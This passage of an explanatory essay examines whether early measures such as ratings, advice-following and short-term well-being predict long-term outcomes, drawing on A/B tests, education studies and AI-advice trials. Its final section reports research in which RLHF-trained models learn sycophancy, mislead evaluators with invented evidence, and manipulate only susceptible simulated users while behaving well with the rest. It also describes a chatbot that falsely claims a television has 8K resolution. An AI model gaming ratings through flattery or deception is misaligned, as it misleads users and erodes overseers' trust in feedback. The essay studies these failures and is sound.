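The choice of trials may make the method look more accurate than it is, since researchers tend to pay for long follow-ups when early effects are large and look likely to last. On the other hand, nobody designed these surveys to record the channels a surrogate index needs. Even among these trials, effects followed very different paths. In Pakistan, therapy reduced depression by 39 percentage points after one year but by only 5 after seven. In India, the benefits of giving very poor households assets and training grew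 for seven years.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Researchers at Netflix asked whether a short test would lead to the same decision as a longer one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* used past experiments on recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 variants. For each variant, the researchers predicted the 63-day average of a measure from its first 14 days, then checked whether the prediction and the full result led to the same verdict: better, worse or no clear difference.

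The verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because 79% of the two-month results showed no clear difference, so a rule that ignored the data and always answered "no clear difference" would have been right 79% of the time. (The 95% also seems slightly high. The index gave that verdict for 86.5% of variants, so the two sets of verdicts must have differed in at least 7.5% of cases.)

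Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were also clear improvements at two months. These launches would have included 65% of all the variants that were clear improvements at two months, and none that were clearly harmful by then.

Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the improvements, because Netflix could run more of them. The researchers calculate that the company would need about 53% more tests to gain as much from two-week tests as it does from two-month ones, and that shorter tests could make room for up to four times as many. They assume that extra tests cost almost nothing and that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to fill them.

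As in California, the outcome overlapped with the early data, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Two months is also short compared with a career.

A method can often pick the right option and still get the size of its effect wrong. Suppose three assistants would change life satisfaction at five years by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2 points, but a forecast predicts only 30% of each effect, or +0.12, +0.03 and −0.06. The order and signs are right, so a company using the forecast to choose the best assistant would choose correctly. But if that assistant is worth buying only for a gain of at least 0.2 points, the company would wrongly reject it.

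Even the ranking of options is reliable only if the forecast shrinks every effect by a similar proportion. If it captures 30% of one assistant's gain of 0.4 and 80% of another's gain of 0.2, the forecast gains are 0.12 and 0.16, which puts the worse assistant first. The nine development trials suggest that this could happen when one option is simple and the other complex. At Netflix, the index's average error was close to zero, but large errors were more common than a bell curve would predict.

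Netflix has since judged short-term measures by how much the company would have gained from using them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers applied several rules for deciding what to launch to 123 past tests, then estimated the total gain in the long-term measure under each rule. This method penalises a rule more for missing a large improvement than a small one. Netflix adopted the new measure that did well. The researchers had chosen the 123 tests because they expected to run similar ones next.

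Specialists at other platforms also find that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered 26 experts for a workshop, cite Microsoft researchers who could not find any experiment in which a clear early effect became a clear effect in the opposite direction. But teams stop obviously bad experiments early, so the later effects of those experiments are unknown.

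### When the treatment continues

Job training ends, but people may consult an assistant every week for years. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, show that an ordinary surrogate index answers the wrong question in such cases. Write 1 for a month with the assistant and 0 for a month without it. After a one-month experiment, the index estimates

average of Y(1, 0, 0, …, 0) − average of Y(0, 0, 0, …, 0)

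which is the lasting effect of one month's use. The company wants to know

average of Y(1, 1, 1, …, 1) − average of Y(0, 0, 0, …, 0)

which is the effect of using the assistant throughout. Suppose, as an invented example, that each month of use permanently lowers the clerk's confidence in making decisions alone by 0.1 points. Even a perfect forecast from the first month would show a loss of 0.1, but after a year of use the loss would be 1.2.

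Effects can also weaken as people get used to a change, or grow over time. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Pinterest added notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year.

Occasionally an effect reverses over time. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. If the company's goal was to get people to use its site, a decision based on the early figures would have been wrong in both cases.

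Huang and colleagues forecast one period at a time. They estimate how the treatment and a user's activity in one period affect activity in the next, then repeat the step as far ahead as they need. They tested the method on two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each. On average, its bias was 59.8% smaller than that of two simpler forecasts, one of which held the effect constant. The method still depends on later periods working like earlier ones.

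*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a different error, which occurs when people in the older data continued to receive treatment. Suppose clerks who liked their first session with a careers adviser went back for ten more, and the extra sessions raised their pay. In an index built from their records, early satisfaction would predict the benefit of all eleven sessions, so the index would overestimate the effect of a single session with a new adviser. Researchers therefore can't correct every forecast by adding the nine trials' average shortfall, because some forecasts are already too high.

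### Early gains that reversed, and gains that came late

Early results from Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programme overstated its later benefits. Lipsey, Farran and Durkin (2018) studied 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to centres with too few places. A lottery decided who got an offer and who went on a waiting list. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the researchers tested 1,076 children whose parents had consented, and those who had attended the programme were ahead. The other children caught up during kindergarten.

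Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) report that by sixth grade, the children who had won a place had lower state test scores and more disciplinary problems than those who had not, and were more likely to receive special education. A forecast based on the first tests would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The trial does not show why, and sixth-grade scores are themselves an early measure of how a child's life will go.

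The Moving to Opportunity experiment produced the opposite error. In the 1990s, it enrolled 4,604 families in public housing in five American cities. A lottery gave some families a voucher they could use only in a low-poverty neighbourhood, others an ordinary housing voucher, and the rest no voucher. Follow-up studies found no clear improvement in the parents' earnings or the children's test scores, so the vouchers looked like a failure as an economic policy.

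Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) later examined the children's tax records as adults. Those who were under 13 when their families joined, and whose families used the restricted voucher to move, earned $3,477 (31%) more a year in their mid-twenties. Children who were already teenagers gained nothing and may have lost slightly, perhaps because moving disrupted their lives.

The parents' earnings never rose, so the parents' results were accurate. But they would have been a poor surrogate for the effect on the whole family, because the people who gained most were too young to have any earnings, and their gain did not show up in their test scores.

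### Professors at the Air Force Academy

Students rate their professors at the end of a course, before anyone knows how well the teaching prepared them for later courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared those ratings with students' later results at the US Air Force Academy, where the rules remove several problems that make such comparisons unreliable elsewhere.

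| Usual problem | At the academy |
|---|---|
| Stronger students choose particular professors | The registrar assigns students to classes at random |
| Professors set and mark their own exams | All calculus classes take the same exams, and professors divide the questions among themselves for marking |
| Students who struggle drop the subject | Everyone must take the later mathematics, physics and engineering courses |

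The data covered 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. To check the random assignment, Carrell and West drew 10,000 imaginary classes for every real one and found that the real classes' test scores were consistent with chance. They then estimated two effects for each introductory calculus professor, one on students' calculus grades and one on their grades in later courses that required calculus. They also checked whether later professors appeared to affect students' earlier calculus grades, which is impossible, and found no such effect.

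Calculus professors affected their students' calculus grades and later grades by about the same amount. Having a professor who was one standard deviation better raised grades by 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus was about 0.6% of the final mark. But the professors whose students did well in calculus were generally not those whose students did well later. Professors with more than three years' experience ranked lower than newer colleagues for their effect on calculus grades, but higher for their effect on later grades.

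Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who raised their calculus grades. Depending on the rating question, an average rating one point higher was associated with a calculus effect 0.49 to 0.70 standard deviations higher and an effect on later courses 0.39 to 0.59 standard deviations lower. This held even when students rated how much they had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings and the seventh-best calculus results.

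Carrell and West's estimates also show how a good predictor can fail as a surrogate. Some classes did unusually well in calculus for reasons unrelated to the professor, perhaps a lucky mix of students, and kept almost all of that advantage in later courses. The advantage that came from having a particular professor did not last, and the estimated share that carried over was slightly negative, at −14%. Someone looking through old records could therefore find that classes with high calculus grades did well later and wrongly conclude that calculus grades identify the professors who prepare students best.

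Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught what was on it while others spent time on deeper understanding. Easy success in calculus may also have left students with poor study habits. Or students with disappointing grades may have worked harder afterwards, in which case worse teaching could improve later results.

Carrell and West's evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. They write there that professors who excel at raising grades in their own course harm students' later achievement, but they estimate the covariance between the two effects at −0.0004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. The professors differed so little that the covariance had to be within about ±0.0026, so the interval includes every possible value. Carrell and West also report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings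 on the two effects, but the figures from their model imply a correlation of only about −0.15.

The evidence on ratings is better, but only three of the six negative results are significant at the 5% level, and the same students answered all six questions, so their answers are not independent. In an earlier version of the study, which covered all subjects, ratings were described only as "poor predictors" of later achievement. Students also took the later courses within a few years, so the study cannot show which professors improved their careers.

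The results for military cadets may also not apply to other students, because cadets all have to serve as officers for five years after graduating. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2010) studied a more ordinary institution, Bocconi University in Milan, using records of students who started in 1998 and whom the university had assigned to classes at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses again received worse ratings, and teachers whose own exams produced high grades received better ones.

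Braga and colleagues argue that good teachers demand effort, which weaker students resent. Consistent with this, ratings matched teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-ability students. Ratings were also lower on cold and rainy days, so they partly reflected how students felt at the time. However, Bocconi's teachers marked their own students' exams, so generous marking may explain some of the high grades.

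More recent evidence from Texas contradicts the negative link. Warnick, Light and Yim (2025) found in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* that Texas Tech University instructors with better ratings had slightly better effects on students' grades in the next semester. Ratings were unrelated to instructors' effects on earnings six years after students started college. Ratings were most closely related to lenient grading, with a correlation nearly twice as strong as the one with effects on next-semester grades.

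Texas students chose their own instructors, so Warnick and colleagues compared students who had previously taken similar courses. They had tested this method at Purdue University, where course assignments were partly random. It ranked instructors similarly to the random assignments, with a correlation of 0.83. The method is less reliable than the academy's lottery, but it let them study earnings, which matter more to most students than a grade in the next course. They estimate that the average student would earn about 2.7% more if universities decided which temporary instructors to keep based on their effect on earnings instead of their ratings.

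## What do user ratings and early follow-ups show about AI advice?

Researchers could check students' ratings of their professors because the students went on to take more courses. People who ask an AI for advice leave no similar record, so the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 British adults and contacted them again two to three weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants followed the advice but were no better off at the follow-up than a comparison group. The researchers also recorded four early signs that a company might use as surrogates: how people rated the advice, whether they intended to follow it, whether they did, and how they felt straight after getting it.

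### The AI Security Institute trial

The trial took place in July 2025. Each participant chose to talk about health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about that part of their life, and filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being. They were then randomly assigned to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

In eight of the groups, people discussed a problem of their own. These groups differed only in the model's instructions, which combined three choices in every possible way: whether to stress safety, whether to give specific and actionable advice, and whether to use the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked with the same model about a hobby or interest.

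All participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to answer them again and say whether they had followed the advice.

| Measure | Advice groups minus control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | +16 points (75.6% against 59.5%) | +10 to +22 |
| Well-being straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
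| Well-being two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.04 |

(The well-being score combines 90 questionnaire items, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.)

The control group could report following advice because GPT-4o offers tips on hobbies too. The trial therefore compares two kinds of AI conversation and does not show whether either is better than no conversation or a talk with a friend. Luettgau and colleagues think that chatting about a hobby briefly cheered people up, so the immediate drop (−0.09) may be partly because discussing a problem is less fun.

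The follow-up came two to three weeks after the conversation, which is short even compared with Levitt's coin experiment, although the paper calls the results "long-term". A clerk who resigned on the day of the conversation might still have been working their notice. The trial also used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT no longer offers.

### Immediate ratings

Luettgau and colleagues collected ratings of the advice and later measured well-being in the same people, but their main analyses don't test whether the ratings predicted well-being. The largest study of ratings, from Anthropic, compares them with what users wrote in their conversations.

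In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might declare a user's partner "toxic" or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged. The researchers had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

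The data on approval come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or taken on someone else's judgement, and these users often expressed regret.

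Anthropic's summary of the study describes a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The data support this only loosely. Nobody rated the same advice twice, so the comparison is between different conversations, and the classification depended partly on users' own remarks. A comment like "I should have listened to my own intuition" counted as a sign of regret, and someone who writes that will naturally press thumbs down. "You've opened my eyes" counted as a sign that someone had adopted a false belief, and people who write that probably press thumbs up.

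A second rating after a year could catch decisions that people regret, but it would miss mistakes they never recognise. Suppose an assistant wrongly convinces a clerk that a manager is plotting against them, and the clerk resigns. The clerk may be just as grateful for the advice five years later.

The ratings also call for caution because users choose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic acknowledges that they probably pick unusually good or bad ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply pleased the user. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who come looking for agreement may simply rate generously. But the pattern held across all topics, so the riskier conversations probably didn't score well only because they were about more popular subjects.

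Companies also train preference models to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and can use those scores to guide an assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models could tell risky answers from safer ones. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a risky answer, such as one where a user asks to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. The share of risky replies among those picked would have risen as the batches grew if the model tended to score them higher than safer ones, and fallen if it tended to score them lower.

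The share hardly changed. The preference model did not favour risky answers, as users appeared to, but it did not make them less common either, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The result is approximate because the conversations were artificial and the model that judged the replies sometimes classified similar ones differently for no apparent reason.

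Experiments give stronger evidence about what raises ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. In one experiment, 804 people read an AI's response to a made-up conflict, and in the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. In both experiments, people given the sycophantic AI rated its responses about 9% higher for quality than the other group rated theirs. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

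A company that chose between these two assistants by their ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to repair their relationships. But Cheng and colleagues took all their measurements in the same sitting, so we don't know who later apologised or whose relationships suffered. Willingness to repair is only a candidate surrogate, and it isn't always good, since some participants in the second experiment may have been in the right. The experiments do show that two plausible early measurements can move in opposite directions, in which case they can't both be reliable guides to the same long-term outcome.

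Ratings also depend on how long people have used an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed data from 992 people who had discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had information about them from a questionnaire, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. Ratings of usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a day in all three groups, or more than half a point between the first day and the fifth. Ratings of competence and closeness rose at about the same rate. A company that compared a new assistant with one its users already knew could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for a difference in quality.

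The same study suggests how ratings could miss the harm done when AI replaces friends as a source of advice. After five days, people who had used the version with a memory or the version without personal information felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People who had used the questionnaire version showed no such drop for friends or experts, although the difference between the groups was statistically clear only for experts. Usefulness ratings rose by similar amounts in every group, so they did not reflect this difference. Every group talked to an AI, so the study can't show whether the AI caused the drop or whether five days of thinking about difficult relationships did.

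### Intention to follow the advice

Intention to follow the advice was the best predictor of following it among the ratings that Luettgau and colleagues collected straight after the conversation. Each extra point of intention nearly doubled the odds of following the advice among people who gave the same answers to the other questions. For someone with a 76% chance of following it, one more point would mean a chance of about 86%. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

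Ratings of the advice's concreteness, safety or value did not clearly improve the prediction. They could still be useful on their own, because people who think advice is valuable usually intend to follow it. Because of this overlap, the ratings can add little to a statistical model that already includes intention.

Intending to follow advice is therefore a reasonable early sign of following it. But intention can stand in for a long-term outcome only if following the advice is also good for people, and using it this way could easily reward the wrong qualities in an assistant. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had flattered them more or seemed more eager for their approval. A broader sycophancy score showed no clear link, and the study did not vary flattery at random, so the finding only justifies further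 research.

In Akbulut and colleagues' study, willingness to take advice changed within days. After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the version without personal information, by 0.39 points for the questionnaire version and 0.34 for the version with a memory. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest for the questionnaire version. Extending the daily trends to the fifth day gives gaps of about 0.19 for the questionnaire version and 0.26 for the version with a memory, although the narrowing for the version with a memory could be chance.

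For the questionnaire version, a one-day test would therefore have measured a gap about twice as large as the one on day five. The first day was an even stranger time to test the version with a memory, because its memory was still empty. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI's instructions on how to personalise may have put people off.

Luettgau and colleagues found the opposite effect at follow-up, when 77.7% of people whose details GPT-4o had seen said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The two studies used different models and instructions, so they don't strictly conflict. But intention may predict which users will follow a given assistant's advice without predicting which of two assistants' advice more people will follow.

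### Advice-following

Whether people acted on advice looks like a better surrogate than how they rated it, since much advice can do little good or harm until they act on it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, well-being improved more among people who followed the advice than among people who didn't.

| Group | Followers' extra gain straight after the conversation | Followers' extra gain two to three weeks later |
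|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Hobby chat | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Following GPT-4o's personal advice brought no larger gain than following a tip about a hobby, which suggests that the personal advice itself was not what helped. Participants who followed the advice also rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than those who didn't, and this gap was the same in both groups. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good. But people who were already keen to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, which would make motivation a confounder. Luettgau and colleagues add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

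The column for the day itself supports the sceptical explanation. Straight after the conversation, hardly anyone could have acted on the advice, yet those who would later report following it had already gained more. In the advice groups, this head start was nearly half the size of the later gap, and in the hobby group it was about three-quarters. An action can't cause an improvement that came before it. (The remaining growth in the gap could have a similar explanation, because people reported their well-being and whether they had followed the advice in the same session. Someone in a good mood may remember having done more.)

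It is also possible to check what advice-following would have forecast. Suppose the whole 0.11 were a real effect of following. Personal advice raised the share of followers by 16 percentage points compared with the hobby chat, so the forecast would be

0.16 × 0.11 ≈ +0.02

The actual difference was −0.02, but its interval runs from −0.07 to +0.04, so the trial cannot rule out the forecast. Even under this generous assumption, the calculation shows that a large rise in advice-following would bring little benefit.

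Personalisation provides a better test. It raised following by about 4 percentage points, so the forecast gain in well-being was 0.04 × 0.11, or less than 0.005. The measured gain at follow-up was 0.05 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08), more than ten times the forecast. If that gain is real, most of it must have been a direct effect of personalisation rather than a result of following the advice, and a company that used advice-following as its surrogate would have missed nearly all of it. People may have felt better understood. The gain could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several features of the instructions and only this one made a difference. Even with personalisation, people who got advice were no better off than the control group.

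A more basic objection is that people can follow bad advice. In this trial, a separate model checked every reply and blocked those it judged harmful. The researchers counted only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages as potentially harmful before any were blocked. Participants who followed advice were therefore mostly acting on harmless suggestions, so we can learn little from the results about assistants that sometimes give dangerous ones.

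People also seemed to trust the advice on serious matters. More than 60% followed advice that a model had rated as high-stakes, and 62% followed the advice when their problem was very severe. If people don't become more selective as the stakes rise, a high rate of following advice is weak evidence that they have checked it and found it sound.

The rate at which people follow advice also depends on the topic. Among 1,698 participants who discussed health, relationships or careers with an AI, 73.0% of those who discussed health followed the advice, compared with 64.8% of those who discussed careers. An assistant could therefore raise this rate by attracting more health questions.

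Finally, Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports. Akbulut and colleagues' study shows how such reports can differ from a record. An analysis of messages found that people using the version with a memory revealed personal information at a faster-growing rate than people using the version without personal information, but they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. A payroll record could confirm that the clerk resigned, but no comparable record exists to show whether someone followed an assistant's advice to be more patient with a sister.

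### Early well-being

Asking people how they are comes closer to the outcome that matters than asking what they think of the advice, but the timing is crucial. In the AI Security Institute trial, personal advice looked slightly harmful when well-being was measured straight after the conversation, but the difference had almost disappeared within three weeks. A company that relied on the immediate score might have withdrawn personal advice because of a temporary dip in mood.

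Early well-being, like the clerk's savings, was a poor guide to the effect of the advice, even though it strongly predicted later well-being. An analyst could easily have trusted that score, because the correlation between any two of the three well-being measurements was at least 0.89.

The immediate score was a better guide for comparing two versions of the adviser. People who got personalised advice were 0.07 below the control group straight after the conversation and level with it at the follow-up. The overall averages imply that people without personalisation were about 0.11 below at first and 0.04 below later, so the personalised version was slightly ahead both times. The differences are tiny and the figures are rounded, so this one match is weak evidence that the immediate score predicts the later one. But both versions involved talking about a problem, so the discomfort of doing that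 would largely cancel out when they are compared with each other, though not when either is compared with a hobby chat.

Averages can also hide people who get worse. Luettgau and colleagues found that in every group, including the control, about 6–8% of participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety that had crossed a clinical threshold or clearly worsened by the follow-up. The similar rates are reassuring about one conversation in a general sample, but the trial did not focus on people in crisis or people who consult an assistant every day.

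A longer trial gives more encouraging evidence about early well-being. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half free access to an app, Mindsurf. The app has an AI that users can talk to and guided exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The control group waited six months for access.

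| Outcome | Improvement at one month | Improvement at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mental health | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Depression | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Well-being | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Stress | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Healthy habits and daily functioning | 0.32 | 0.19 |

(Improvements are relative to the control group, in standard deviations. Overall figures are approximate.)

The app's effect on mental health was nearly the same at six months as at one month, but its effect on stress had halved. The app also reduced the share of women with severe depression by about a quarter, so the average gain did not hide a rise in severe cases.

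Early well-being was a better predictor here than in the British trial for several reasons. The first survey came after a month, by which time a brief lift or dip from a single conversation would have faded. The app taught skills such as breathing exercises and sleep routines, and at six months participants were still practising what it recommended. The early and late surveys measured the same things, so the forecast only had to estimate how long the effect would last. Forecasting the clerk's earnings from the clerk's mood would be much harder. Most of the outcomes were self-reported, and by six months 18% of the women had stopped answering the surveys, though at similar rates in both groups.

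A month was not an arbitrary wait, either. Angelucci and colleagues sent weekly messages asking participants to choose a happy, neutral or sad face. After one week, women with the app were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy face. The difference peaked at around 20 points in weeks four to six and then shrank, though it never disappeared. A company that stopped after a week would have seen only half of the peak effect. (Women with the app were less likely to answer these messages, by 9 percentage points, so the weekly figures are less reliable than the surveys.)

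Expert forecasts were not accurate enough to replace measurement. Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental health specialists to forecast the study's results. The experts came close on how many women would still be using the app, but they expected mental health to improve by about 0.12 standard deviations at eight weeks, less than half the actual improvement.

Use is another convenient surrogate because companies record it automatically, but it was a poor measure of Mindsurf's benefit. Of the women who had access to the app, 82% used it in the first week, 36% in the eighth and 10% in the twenty-sixth, yet most of the benefit remained at six months. The women whose mental health improved most were also not the heaviest users.

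Angelucci and colleagues also tested the effect of use directly by randomly assigning women to full access for either three or six months. The longer access increased total use by 39%, which a company that judged its product by use would have counted as a success, but it produced no detectable further improvement in mental health.

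## What happens when an assistant is trained on a short-term measure?

A company that judged Mindsurf by how much people used it would have overrated the longer access. Training the app to increase use could have been a worse mistake, because training creates new versions rather than only comparing existing ones, and it keeps whatever changes increase use, whether or not they help anyone.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a preference model on people's verdicts, then train the assistant to give more of the kinds of answer that the preference model scores highly. Training on thumbs up rewards solving the clerk's problem, but it also rewards flattery. If flattery is easier to learn, thumbs up will become more common but a weaker sign of good advice.

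This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). The law is only a general warning, and how much damage a target does depends on what kind of error the measure contains.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose an assistant drafts 16 answers to the clerk's question and a rating decides which one the clerk sees. Each answer has a true quality, meaning how much it would help in the long run, and the rating is that quality plus a random error:

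score = true quality + error

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best of 16 draws from such a curve averages about 1.77, so someone who could see true quality would pick an answer worth about 1.77 on average. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and therefore a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

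The answer with that score is worth much less than 2.5, because it probably won partly by luck. Gao and colleagues give the formula for its expected quality, which with averages of zero is

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, this is half the score, or about 1.25. The company still gets a far better answer than a random draft, which would be worth 0 on average.

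Calibration corrects the forecast. If old records show that answers scoring 2.5 turn out to be worth 1.25, the company can halve every score and expect the right amount. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat because scores can be corrected this way. But halving every score doesn't change which answer ranks first, so the company still gets 1.25 rather than 1.77. It would need a more accurate rating to close that gap.

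In this example, choosing from more answers never lowers the average quality of the highest-scoring one. The best of 1,000 answers would score about 4.6 and have a quality of about 2.3. But this depends on the bell curve. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 also contains flattery that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality. A set of 16 answers usually contains no such answer, and the highest-scoring one has an average quality of 1.07. A set of 100 contains at least one 63% of the time, and the average quality of the highest-scoring answer falls to 0.77.

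*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the general result that the law is weak when errors follow a bell curve and strong when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality. In the strong case, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and quality are unrelated and find that the kind of effect does not change as long as extremes of both are rare.

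### When the adviser learns to produce the error

So far the errors have been accidental, and the company has only chosen among drafts. Training also changes how the assistant writes them. The table continues the example with two invented assistants that have learned to please. The forecast is half the score, based on the old records.

| Best of 16 answers from | Score | Calibrated forecast | True quality |
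|---|---|---|---|
| The original assistant | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One that adds 2 points of flattery to every answer | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| One that adds the flattery and loses 1 point of quality | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The last assistant has a better score and a better calibrated forecast than the original, but it is much worse. The records are accurate, but they cover answers from an assistant that had not learned to flatter, so the comparability assumption fails. To recalibrate, the company would have to wait until it learned the true quality of the new assistant's answers.

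Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure with a large preference model in place of people. Its verdicts counted as the truth, and smaller models learned to imitate them from examples. The researchers then selected or trained answers to score well with a smaller model. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For picking the best of several answers, the true gain followed

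true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the original model would write, and α and β are constants for each preference model. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and by twice that distance it is all gone. Larger preference models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more pressure.

Random error alone could not have caused the fall, since it only shrinks the gain. Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers unlike any the preference model had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, and a preference model may then keep rewarding length well beyond it. Collecting fresh ratings during training helps because people can mark down the absurdly long answers. But it doesn't correct people's own errors, since a clerk who likes flattery will still rate it highly.

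Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can lead a model to exploit people's errors. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes to check each one. In one version, the training signal came from the preferences of ordinary users on a public chatbot-comparison site. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

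So approval became a weaker sign of a correct answer, although nobody had set out to train a misleading model. The evaluators had only three minutes, and a clerk would think about resigning for longer than that. But they also had the passage to check and a bonus for being right, while the clerk cannot look up how the next five years will go.

A check of typical conversations could miss manipulation that a model has learned from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

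### Rating advice after its outcome

Wen and colleagues could check answers against a key, but advice also has consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and measured how satisfied users were and how well they chose. In each task, a user picks one of three options or none. The chatbot can see every option's price and eight other features, which the user has to ask about. The user has one firm requirement and sometimes also wants a low price.

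Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as follows:

- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for choosing an option that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement ÷ the price paid

In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and two of the three available qualified, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the $1,438 television would score 1, and buying the $1,860 one would score 0.77 (1,438 ÷ 1,860). The shopper bought the third, at $1,010, after a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended it and claimed that it had 8K resolution, though the listing didn't specify a resolution.

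The chatbots were small by 2025 standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and their training feedback was simulated. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, made their choices and compared the service of two chatbots, producing 10,000 training comparisons per task. In the ordinary version, it made this comparison right after the conversation. In the alternative, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, it was first told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

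The figures below are for shopping advice from the 7-billion-parameter model, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Fixed set of comparisons | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| New answers scored during training | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
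| New answers scored during training | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

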